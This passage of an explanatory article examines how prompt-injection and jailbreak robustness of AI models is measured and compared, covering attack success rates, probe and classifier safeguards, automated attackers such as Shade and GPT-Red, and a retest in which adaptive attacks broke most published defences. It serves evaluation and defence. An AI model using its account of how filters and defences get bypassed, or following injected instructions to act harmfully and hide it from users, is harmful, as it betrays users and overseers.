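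Counting successes by attempt or by scenario also affects comparisons between models. In the browser test without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and about 12 against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model Anthropic released shortly before. By attempt, Opus 5 was about four times as vulnerable. By scenario, the two were nearly equal, because the successes fell in 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would therefore be a much easier target for an attacker with only one try, but only slightly easier for one with ten.

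Scenario-level rates depend on the number of tries, so they are hard to compare across tests. In the table, 32.5% of coding scenarios broke, compared with 8.5% of browser-use scenarios, but the coding attacker had 20 times as many tries. If the 13 broken coding scenarios were all equally vulnerable, ten tries would have broken about 2 of the 40 (5%), and coding would look safer than browser use.

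### When the two rates move in different directions

Safeguards usually lower the attempt-level rate but don't always lower the number of scenarios broken. The table below gives four cases. The two for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, come from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, and the other two appear in both that card and the Opus 5 card.

| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
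|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, coding, no extended reasoning | 45.26% → 8.70% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use, no extended reasoning | 14.4% → 6.32% | 9 → 11 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, extended reasoning | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, coding, extended reasoning | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |

In the first case, the safeguards eliminated about four fifths of the successful attacks, but every scenario was still broken at least once. If 1.5% of attempts succeed, 200 tries have about a 95% chance of breaking a scenario, so reducing its rate from 45% to 9% doesn't visibly change the number of scenarios broken. The safeguards therefore help a user whose attacker gets one or two tries, but are almost useless if the attacker gets 200.

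The increases in the other three cases are probably chance. If 0.5% of attempts in a scenario succeed, all 200 attempts will still fail 37% of the time, so the same scenario may have a successful attack in one run and none in the next. For Mythos 5, the number of successful attempts only fell from about 36 to about 33, but those 33 were spread over more scenarios. We therefore can't conclude from the last column that probes made Mythos 5 easier to attack, or from the attempt-level rates that they helped it much.

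### What "with safeguards" covers

Anthropic uses two kinds of protection in these tests. The probes flag incoming text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the email assistant, a probe would scan the incoming newsletter, and the classifier would check the message the assistant tried to send.

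The coding and computer-use tests used the probes alone, while the browser test used auto mode. The Opus 5 card labels its columns accordingly. The earlier Sonnet 5 card lists the same coding and computer-use results for Opus 4.8 under the heading "with safeguards", so someone who read only that card might reasonably assume that the results showed the full protection of a finished product.

Results differed greatly under the two kinds of protection. With probes on, attackers still broke 8 of the 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning. With auto mode on, they broke 1 of the 129 browser scenarios, with a single successful attempt out of 1,290. "Opus 4.8 with safeguards" could refer to either configuration. Auto mode may be much stronger, or browser attacks may be easier to block. The published figures can't separate these explanations because Anthropic gives no auto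 mode results for computer use and no results for probes alone in the browser.

Anthropic argues that auto mode is strong because its two layers, the probes and the classifier, act at different points, so an attack has to defeat each independently. Suppose the probes miss one injection in ten and the classifier misses one dangerous action in ten. One attack in a hundred gets past both if the misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if the same attacks fool both layers. A request that looks like ordinary business might fool both, because neither its text nor the resulting action would seem suspicious. Acting at different points makes unrelated misses more plausible but doesn't guarantee them, and testers would need separate results for each layer to check whether the misses are related.

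The zero successes against Opus 5 with auto mode are encouraging mainly because about 48 attempts using the same attacks succeeded without safeguards. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number from about 406 to 1. If the models had resisted every attack without safeguards, the test couldn't have shown whether the safeguards helped. Even so, 0 of 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% of scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks with auto mode on.

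Safeguards with the same name can also change over time. In an earlier post about its browser extension, Anthropic compared two versions of the extension's safeguards using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts on the bare model, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The original safeguards had done little for either model. An attack success rate reported for Opus 4.5 "with safeguards" would have been out of date as soon as Anthropic updated the extension, even though the model was the same.

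That test also had a different denominator. Anthropic divided the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered. If an agent encounters 80 of 100 planted attacks and follows 4, its rate is 5% rather than 4%. In the Opus 5 test, the agent always viewed the attack, so both calculations would give the same rate.

### The reasoning setting

Most recent Claude models can reason at length before acting, and users or developers can often switch this extended reasoning off. Anthropic found that its effect on Opus 4.8 without safeguards varied by setting. Extended reasoning cut the attempt-level attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, and made little difference in computer use.

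Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, though the changes were much smaller. Its rate was slightly higher with extended reasoning in coding (0.56% against 0.41%) and slightly lower in the browser (3.70% against 4.30%). Anthropic doesn't explain either pattern. A developer therefore can't assume turning extended reasoning on will make an agent safer, or that a result obtained with it on will hold with it off. The 31.5% browser rate for the bare Opus 4.8 is the worse of two published figures, and somebody who quotes it may not know the other exists.

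### The attacker

The same bare model can also seem robust against one attacker and weak against another. For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long bug bounty, which offered prizes for successful attacks. Expert red-teamers attacked several models in 11 new scenarios without knowing which model was which. Against Opus 4.8, 0.41% of their attempts succeeded in coding and 0.07% in computer use. Shade's success rates against the same model with extended reasoning were 7.03% in coding and 7.14% in computer use, about 17 and 100 times as high.

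This doesn't mean that Shade is 100 times as skilled as the experts. The scenarios were different, and Shade had trained on its own scenarios. The contest rules also lowered the experts' success rate. Each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario against each model, but all their failed attempts counted in the denominator. An expert who found an attack that always worked would therefore add only one success to the total, while Shade could add up to 200 by repeating such an attack.

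The choice of attacker also changes how models compare, so a buyer could see little difference between two models or a very large one, depending on the test. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tied at 0.19% overall in the bug bounty and were close on the static benchmark, where 5.5% and 5.9% of attackers were expected to succeed within 15 attempts. But against Shade in coding, Opus 4.8's rate was 7.03% and Sonnet 5's was 0.31%, and against the professional red-teamers in the browser, the rates were 31.5% and 0.93%.

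The models Shade trained against may be part of the explanation. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.6's coding results aren't directly comparable with the others, because Shade had trained against that model and should be expected to do better on it. Shade's success against other models may also depend partly on how closely they resemble the ones it trained against. In coding tests without extended reasoning, its success rate was 45.26% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.29% against Sonnet 5. That gap might shrink if Shade trained against Sonnet 5 too. It's hard to say by how much, but Shade's unfamiliarity with Sonnet 5 is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

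### The product and the API

The Opus 5 card covers two browser configurations, but Anthropic publishes no browser result for a common third one, Claude Cowork with auto mode off, where the customer has only the probes. The 3.70% was measured without probes, which Cowork always runs, so it describes a version of the product that no customer can use. The 0% that The Decoder reported is for Cowork with auto mode on. With auto mode off, the rate is presumably between 0% and 3.70%. The other tests can't narrow it down much because the probes' effect varied. With extended reasoning, they removed about two thirds of the successful attacks against Opus 5 in coding and about half in computer use. Without extended reasoning, they removed none in computer use.

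Many people use Claude models through products that Anthropic didn't build. A company making an email assistant, for example, can send requests to the model through the API, the interface that lets other software call it. The company writes its own system prompt, chooses the tools and sets the permissions, and its assistant may have none of Cowork's safeguards. The "without safeguards" results are a better guide for this company than the results with auto mode, but only a rough one, because the browser test ran inside Cowork's own software. If the company's assistant asks for confirmation before sending anything, for instance, a successful injection may produce only a harmless draft.

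In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic calls its bug bounty results a lower bound on the practical robustness of deployed systems, because the contest excluded the protections in its products. That is reasonable for Anthropic's own products if the attacks resemble those in the contest, but not for everything that other companies build on the API. A developer could give the model a careless system prompt or a tool that the contest didn't cover, and the resulting agent might be easier to attack than the model was in the contest.

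Products and the API also differ in how models handle harmful requests from users, which is closer to the problem of jailbreaks. The Claude.ai chat service adds a system prompt with safety instructions, which Anthropic found improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt. Sonnet 5 showed no such benefit in long conversations about elections, where it responded appropriately 91% of the time through the API and 87% on Claude.ai, a difference within the margin of error.

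A more recent example is Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick and repetitive work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests with a nearly final version of the Claude.ai system prompt. But its performance declined in longer conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt. The 99.71% figure therefore doesn't show how safely the model will respond in a developer's product that lacks the Claude.ai prompt. Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards for sensitive conversations, such as those about self-harm.

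### From Opus 4.6 to the 5.5 models

In the earlier system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, attack success rates varied widely with the kind of work the model was doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In computer use with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the "breach rate" had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

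These last two figures are almost certainly percentages of scenarios, not of attack attempts, because they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. The figure for Opus 5 that is comparable to the 78.6% is therefore 1 of 14 scenarios. Comparing the 78.6% with Opus 5's attempt-level rate of 0.54% would wrongly suggest a nearly 150-fold improvement in under six months. Going from 11 scenarios to 1 is still a large improvement, provided that the scenarios and the attacker stayed about the same.

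In the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, including against prompt injection, but added that safeguards closed the gap in practice. That claim is about how the two models compare, not how often attacks succeed. In the later tables, attackers broke 15 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and probes on, and 26 of 40 with extended reasoning off.

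The coding rates for Opus 4.8 (7.03%) and Opus 5 (0.56%) are comparable, because Anthropic reports both in the same table with the same attacker. The 0% for Opus 4.6 is not a fair baseline for the Opus 4.8 result, because Shade's training set included Sonnet 4.6 by the time of the later tests, and it may have been a stronger attacker than the one Opus 4.6 faced in February. A less robust model and a stronger attacker would both raise the rate, and readers can't tell from the two cards how much each contributed.

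Even the published result for a single model can change from one card to the next. In one test, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of users' malicious coding requests according to the Sonnet 5 card, but 89.42% according to the Opus 5 card. Its success rate on legitimate security tasks rose from 94.84% to 99.82%. Anthropic attributes such changes to updates to the evaluation. Comparisons between an old and a new model are therefore more reliable when both figures come from the newest card, where Anthropic reports them side by side.

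Responding to the Opus 5 results, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The tests support the second claim but can't settle the first, because each covers only a limited number of specific cases.

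Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic claims only "similar or better" results, which allows for tests that showed no improvement. Among the models evaluated as agents in coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests least often. Resisting hidden instructions from a third party and refusing a user's harmful requests are different abilities, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

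The ranking of Haiku 5.5, released in October, again depends on the test. Help Net Security reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use, so a company that wants a cheap model to summarise text may face less risk than one that wants it to operate a desktop. Most of these tests excluded production safeguards, so they are more relevant to developers using the API than to customers of Anthropic's own products.

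## Can figures from different developers be compared?

Even Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 differed by up to about a hundredfold depending on the attacker. Comparing figures from different developers is harder still because each developer chooses its own tests, units and attackers. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published on prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched.

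### What each developer publishes

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave a single figure, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a user's email. Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. In the model card, it claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and, as VentureBeat noted, reported only improvements over previous models. The red teaming in Google's separate safety framework report tested the model's dangerous capabilities, not its resistance to prompt injection.

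Meta's figures in the comparison are for LlamaFirewall, protective software for its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Two LlamaFirewall components together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. VentureBeat left xAI out of the comparison, and the figures for xAI's Grok models later in this section come from outside testers.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds stronger versions of the known attacks, aimed at search and function calling (the model's requests to other software). In August, OpenAI added results for GPT-Red, a model it trained to find new attacks by playing against defending models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in that test Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from the user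 and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, repeats the GPT-Red test and adds an outside one.

| Developer and model | Surface | Attacks | Result | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 31.5% succeeded | Rate per attempt, 10 per scenario | Off |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known | Score of 0.963 | One score | Not specified |
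| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Connectors | Known | Score of 1.000 | One score | Not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Search and function calling | Known, strengthened | Score of 0.910 | One score | Not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent tasks | GPT-Red | 3.77% succeeded | Rate per attempt | Not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Agent tasks | GPT-Red | 99.79% failed | Rate per attempt | Not specified |
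| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use, tool use | 1,810 from Gray Swan's contests | 8.5% succeeded | Within 15 | On |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | None | No figure | None | Not applicable |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo tasks | Public benchmark | 17.6% → 1.75% succeeded | One rate | Off → on |

Developers also drop tests, which breaks comparisons over time. Starting with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped reporting results for attacks typed directly by users, because it considered hidden instructions the greater threat to businesses. With Astra, OpenAI retired both of its known-attack tests, saying that recent models had saturated them (scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell the models apart). Two months earlier, Sol had scored only 0.910 on one of those tests.

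### Why 0.963 and 31.5% can't be ranked

OpenAI's score measures resistance to attacks and Anthropic's rate measures successful attacks, so comparing them first requires converting one. OpenAI's score of 0.963 corresponds to a failure rate of 3.7%. A reader could then conclude that GPT-5.5 was eight or nine times as secure as Opus 4.8.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the tests differ in nearly everything else. OpenAI replayed attacks it already knew, which a developer can train its models to resist. According to TechRepublic, one technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. Anthropic's red-teamers adapted their attacks and targeted a browser agent, whereas OpenAI placed its attacks in the output of a connector.

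Other results from the same two developers indicate how much these differences matter. Opus 4.8's figure was 31.5% in the browser but 5.5% within 15 attempts on a static benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 on connectors and 0.697 on search and function calling, or failure rates of 0.2% and 30.3%. A rival could cite the 30.3% to make GPT-5.4 look about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser, while OpenAI could cite the 0.2% to make it look 150 times as robust. Readers would learn little about the two models from either comparison.

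A stronger attacker can change the result just as much. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of a Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers had found one in 13%.

VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 on connectors was lower than GPT-5.4's 0.998, a decline that OpenAI hadn't described as a regression. But the GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5 at 1.000. OpenAI explains that its comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. In this case, the reported failure rate fell from 3.7% to less than 0.05%, and the apparent regression disappeared.

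VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's 31.5%, the highest figure in its comparison, reflects well on the company because Anthropic tested four surfaces with adaptive attackers and published the results. That is a fair judgement of Anthropic's disclosure, but it doesn't establish whether Opus 4.8 is more or less secure than its rivals. Buyers who simply picked the developer with the lowest published rate would be rewarding developers for using easy tests.

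### One set of attacks for several models

A static benchmark, such as Gray Swan's set of 1,130 competition attacks, avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan's 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, and the attacks are meant to transfer between models. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the results from July.

| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
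|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The lowest figures may represent only a few successful attacks, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that each scenario has 40 attacks, which is about the average, and that only two attacks in the whole benchmark work on a model, both in the same scenario. An attacker who tries 15 of that scenario's 40 attacks at random misses both with probability (25 × 24)/(40 × 39), or 38%, and so succeeds 62% of the time. The average success rate over all 28 scenarios is then 2.2% with 15 attempts per scenario and 0.18% with one.

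These numbers are close to Opus 5's published rates of 2.0% for 15 attempts and 0.2% for one. If the two working attacks were in different scenarios, the rate for 15 attempts would be 2.7%, about the same as Mythos 5's. The testers may have calculated the rates differently, for instance by running each attack several times, but this hypothetical example suggests that the order of the top two models could depend on one or two attacks. Sol's 20.0%, by contrast, means that attacks worked in at least six of the 28 scenarios, since no scenario can contribute more than 100% to the average.

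Two problems limit the comparison between developers. First, Anthropic tested its Claude models without added safeguards, while the other developers' models ran on public endpoints, the connections open to any paying customer, which may have had safeguards. Any such safeguards would have lowered Sol's rate, so they can't explain why Sol did worse. Second, one of the models was used to source the attacks. If attacks were kept because they worked on that model, the model's rate would be too high relative to the rates of models the attackers had never practised on.

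The definition of success also limits which results the benchmark can be compared with. In a three-week contest of this kind, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Under that rule, an agent that forwards a confidential file and then tells the user about it counts as having resisted the attack. Anthropic's browser test checked the state of the environment, so the same behaviour could count as a successful attack.

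### When the benchmark itself changes

The Astra result comes from a newer edition of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks from contests in the first months of 2026. On this edition, OpenAI reports a rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate on the earlier set of 1,130 attacks was 20.0%. Both Sol results list the same model name and number of attempts, so the seven-point increase presumably comes mostly from the change in attacks, although the testers may also have used different safeguards or snapshots.

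It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% that Astra is four times as vulnerable. Sol appears in both editions, which allows a rough comparison. Astra's rate was 31% of Sol's on the newer set. Applying that ratio to Sol's 20.0% on the older set gives about 6%, which would put Astra near Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. This estimate assumes that the ratio is the same on both sets, which nobody has shown. Astra also had safeguards enabled, while the Claude models did not.

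The outside test is still useful for judging OpenAI's own results. Against GPT-Red, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. Measuring over 15 attempts explains little of this gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the Gray Swan results would correspond to single-attempt rates of 2.1% and 0.6%, a 3.5-fold improvement.

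Training is a likely reason, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to improve the defences of both models, and a model should do best against the kind of attacker it trained with. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to see whether the robustness carried over. Gray Swan's contest attacks offer a similar check for prompt injection. The results on those attacks support OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust than Sol, but suggest a considerably smaller improvement than the GPT-Red figures do.

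### The same models in a different order

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI against both single-message attacks and conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into parts or build up to it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* calls these attacks prompt injections, but most of the tactics it describes are ways for a user to get around a refusal, which are jailbreaks in the sense used here.

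| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro was far easier to attack than Grok with single messages, but far harder in conversation. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also switched order, but this is weaker evidence. Cisco held 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if it divided them equally, and a difference of 8.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance in a sample that small.

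Configuration also affected results within a single model. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%. A ranking that lists "Grok 4.1 Fast" once can show only one of these figures.

Cisco (2026) concludes that single-message benchmarks systematically understate the risk from persistent attackers, and the results for most of the models support this. It recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. But three of Amazon's models did worse with single messages, so a buyer can't correct a single-message rate by multiplying it by a standard factor.

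### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Another way to compare models is by how much an attacker would have to spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents such a measure, which the nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July. It covers jailbreaks that would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but not prompt injection.

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. It called an attack a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber. For each model, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

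| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

Suppose testing one candidate attack costs 50 cents and one candidate in 100 is universal. The attacker can expect to spend about $50 to find one. If only one in 10,000 is universal, the expected cost is $5,000. Unlike an attack success rate, this expected cost accounts for the number of tries. It also distinguishes a method that works repeatedly from a lucky success on one request.

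Some of the choices behind the number are still arbitrary. An attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count, although it might be good enough for a criminal. The $14,000 is a lower limit that depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so it can't show which of the two strongest models is more secure. If the estimate includes what the attacker pays for the model's responses, a price cut by the developer would make the model look less secure.

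FAR.AI also acknowledges that it tested a representative selection of attacks, withheld some, and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. An expert who learned from each success could do much better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The dollar amounts measure how hard an attack is to find with this toolkit and aren't market prices. FAR.AI therefore describes the leaderboard as a floor and says that a model without a known universal jailbreak is not certified secure.

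Even so, the gap between $58 and more than $14,000 is too wide for small changes in the method to reverse. FAR.AI also tested the models with their safeguards, because it set out to rank those safeguards. Its results are therefore closer to what a user of the product would face than those of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which exclude production safeguards.

The leaderboard can't replace a prompt injection test. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two strongest models on the leaderboard, but it had the highest attack success rate of the five models in the table of Gray Swan results from July. Safeguards that stop a user from getting help with a weapon don't necessarily stop an email assistant from following an instruction in a newsletter.

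### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In late 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks. Some of these aren't security tests, such as one that measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without really doing the task. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public, did worst at 94.3%.

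For Google's models, these figures fill part of the gap that VentureBeat found, since they are absolute rates from an outside tester. They don't establish that Gemini 4 Argon is more secure than every Claude model in use. A lead of a fraction of a percentage point may come from very few attacks, as with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Readers also can't compare Argon's 2.3% with the 2.0% that Opus 5 achieved in July unless the attacks and configurations were the same. Sol's rate, for example, changed by more than three times Argon's rate when the collection of attacks grew.

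People who repeat the results can easily leave out the unit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* correctly describes Nemotron's 94.3% as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, lists the same figure, along with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader would naturally conclude that 94 of every 100 attacks on Nemotron succeed. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 17%. Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is a rate per attempt, so comparing it with the 94.3% would make Nemotron look three times as vulnerable, even though its single-attempt rate might be lower.

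In the tracker, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Part of the difference may come from safeguards that closed developers run on their own servers, which downloaded models lack. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that companies that host a model themselves want to know how the model behaves by default.

Gray Swan has an interest in the results. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. It also developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't secure a good result on that measure.

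Gray Swan's tools may also skew comparisons. Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests to train Shade, which Anthropic uses in its own tests. A developer that has worked with Gray Swan's tools may have prepared its models, deliberately or not, for attacks like those in the tracker. A developer that hasn't would then look worse, even if its models were equally robust against attackers who had never taken part in a Gray Swan contest.

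## What does a low or zero success rate show?

In the browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode on, Anthropic's red-teamers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded. The agent could still have a weakness that the scenarios missed by chance, or the attackers may not have found the attack that exploits it. Statistics can put a limit on the first possibility but not the second.

### How much zero successes rule out

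Suppose that attackers would succeed in a share p of all scenarios of this kind. A randomly chosen scenario then holds with probability 1 − p and, as with repeated attempts, n scenarios all hold with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, an unbroken run would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject every p that makes the run less than 5% likely. The largest p left is the 95% upper bound:

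(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Independent trials, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 1,290 | 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The first two rows give the number of scenarios in Anthropic's computer-use and coding tests. Even with zero successes in the computer-use test, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Opus 5's actual result there, 1 of 14, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. In the browser, the upper bound is 2.3% for Opus 5 (0 of 129) and 3.6% for Opus 4.8 (1 of 129), so these two results don't show that the newer model is safer with auto mode on.

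The bound isn't an estimate. The true rate could be zero, and 2.3% is only the highest value that the result doesn't make implausible.

Counting attempts instead of scenarios would give a bound of 0.23%, since all 1,290 attempts failed, but that bound is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that nine failures in a scenario don't change the tenth attempt's chance of success. The results without safeguards suggest that the attempts were not independent. About 48 attempts succeeded in that test, and they fell in only 11 scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts had shared the same independent chance of success, the successes would have been spread over about 41. Some scenarios were easy and most were nearly impossible, so a second failure in the same scenario added much less information than a failure in a new one.

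In the extreme case, the ten attempts at a scenario always succeed or fail together. The 1,290 attempts then provide only as much information as 129 independent ones, and the attempt-level bound is also 2.3%. The appropriate bound is probably between this and the one for fully independent attempts. About 44% of attempts succeeded in the 11 broken scenarios. If scenarios that break under auto mode were similar, a bound of 2.3% of scenarios would correspond to about 1% of attempts. They may be harder to exploit, because only one of ten attempts succeeded in the one scenario broken against Opus 4.8 with auto mode and extended reasoning on.

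Repeating the same scenarios on more models doesn't help much either. Anthropic reports zero successes with auto mode in five configurations of three models, but all five used the same 129 scenarios, so any kind of web page missing from one run was missing from all of them.

Both bounds apply only to scenarios like those sampled. Strictly, the 129 should be a random sample from a larger collection, but Anthropic curated them. The 2.3% is best read as applying to other environments that the same team might have built and the same red-teamers might have attacked, with ten attempts at each. An attacker with more attempts could succeed more often.

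### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how much the attacker matters by retesting 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed set of known attacks, or with generic attack software that was not adapted to the defence.

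Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and tuned it with a large computing budget. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the judge.

| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
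| Filters that screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Meta also used for LlamaFirewall. AgentDojo contains 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). With that many cases, random error around a 2% rate is about one percentage point in either direction. Changing the attacker raised the rate by 94 points. A confidence interval around the 2% would have been narrow and correct, but only for the attacks in the benchmark.

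Static tests go out of date partly because developers can adapt to published attacks. The attacks in a public collection worked on some earlier model when researchers published them. Developers can then train on those attacks or similar ones, and the resulting defence may recognise the collection without resisting anything new. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a novel attack.

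Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning, it often describes an attacker who knows how the defence works, while in security it describes one who revises attacks after seeing the system's responses. Against MELON, an attacker who could only revise attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and one who also knew the defence's design succeeded 95% of the time. The phrase "we tested against adaptive attackers" could refer to either kind.

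Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and compared their results with those of the automated search on a selected subset of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the cases, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the participants because a single success by anyone counted for the whole group. Even so, people may still break a system that withstands an automated attacker.

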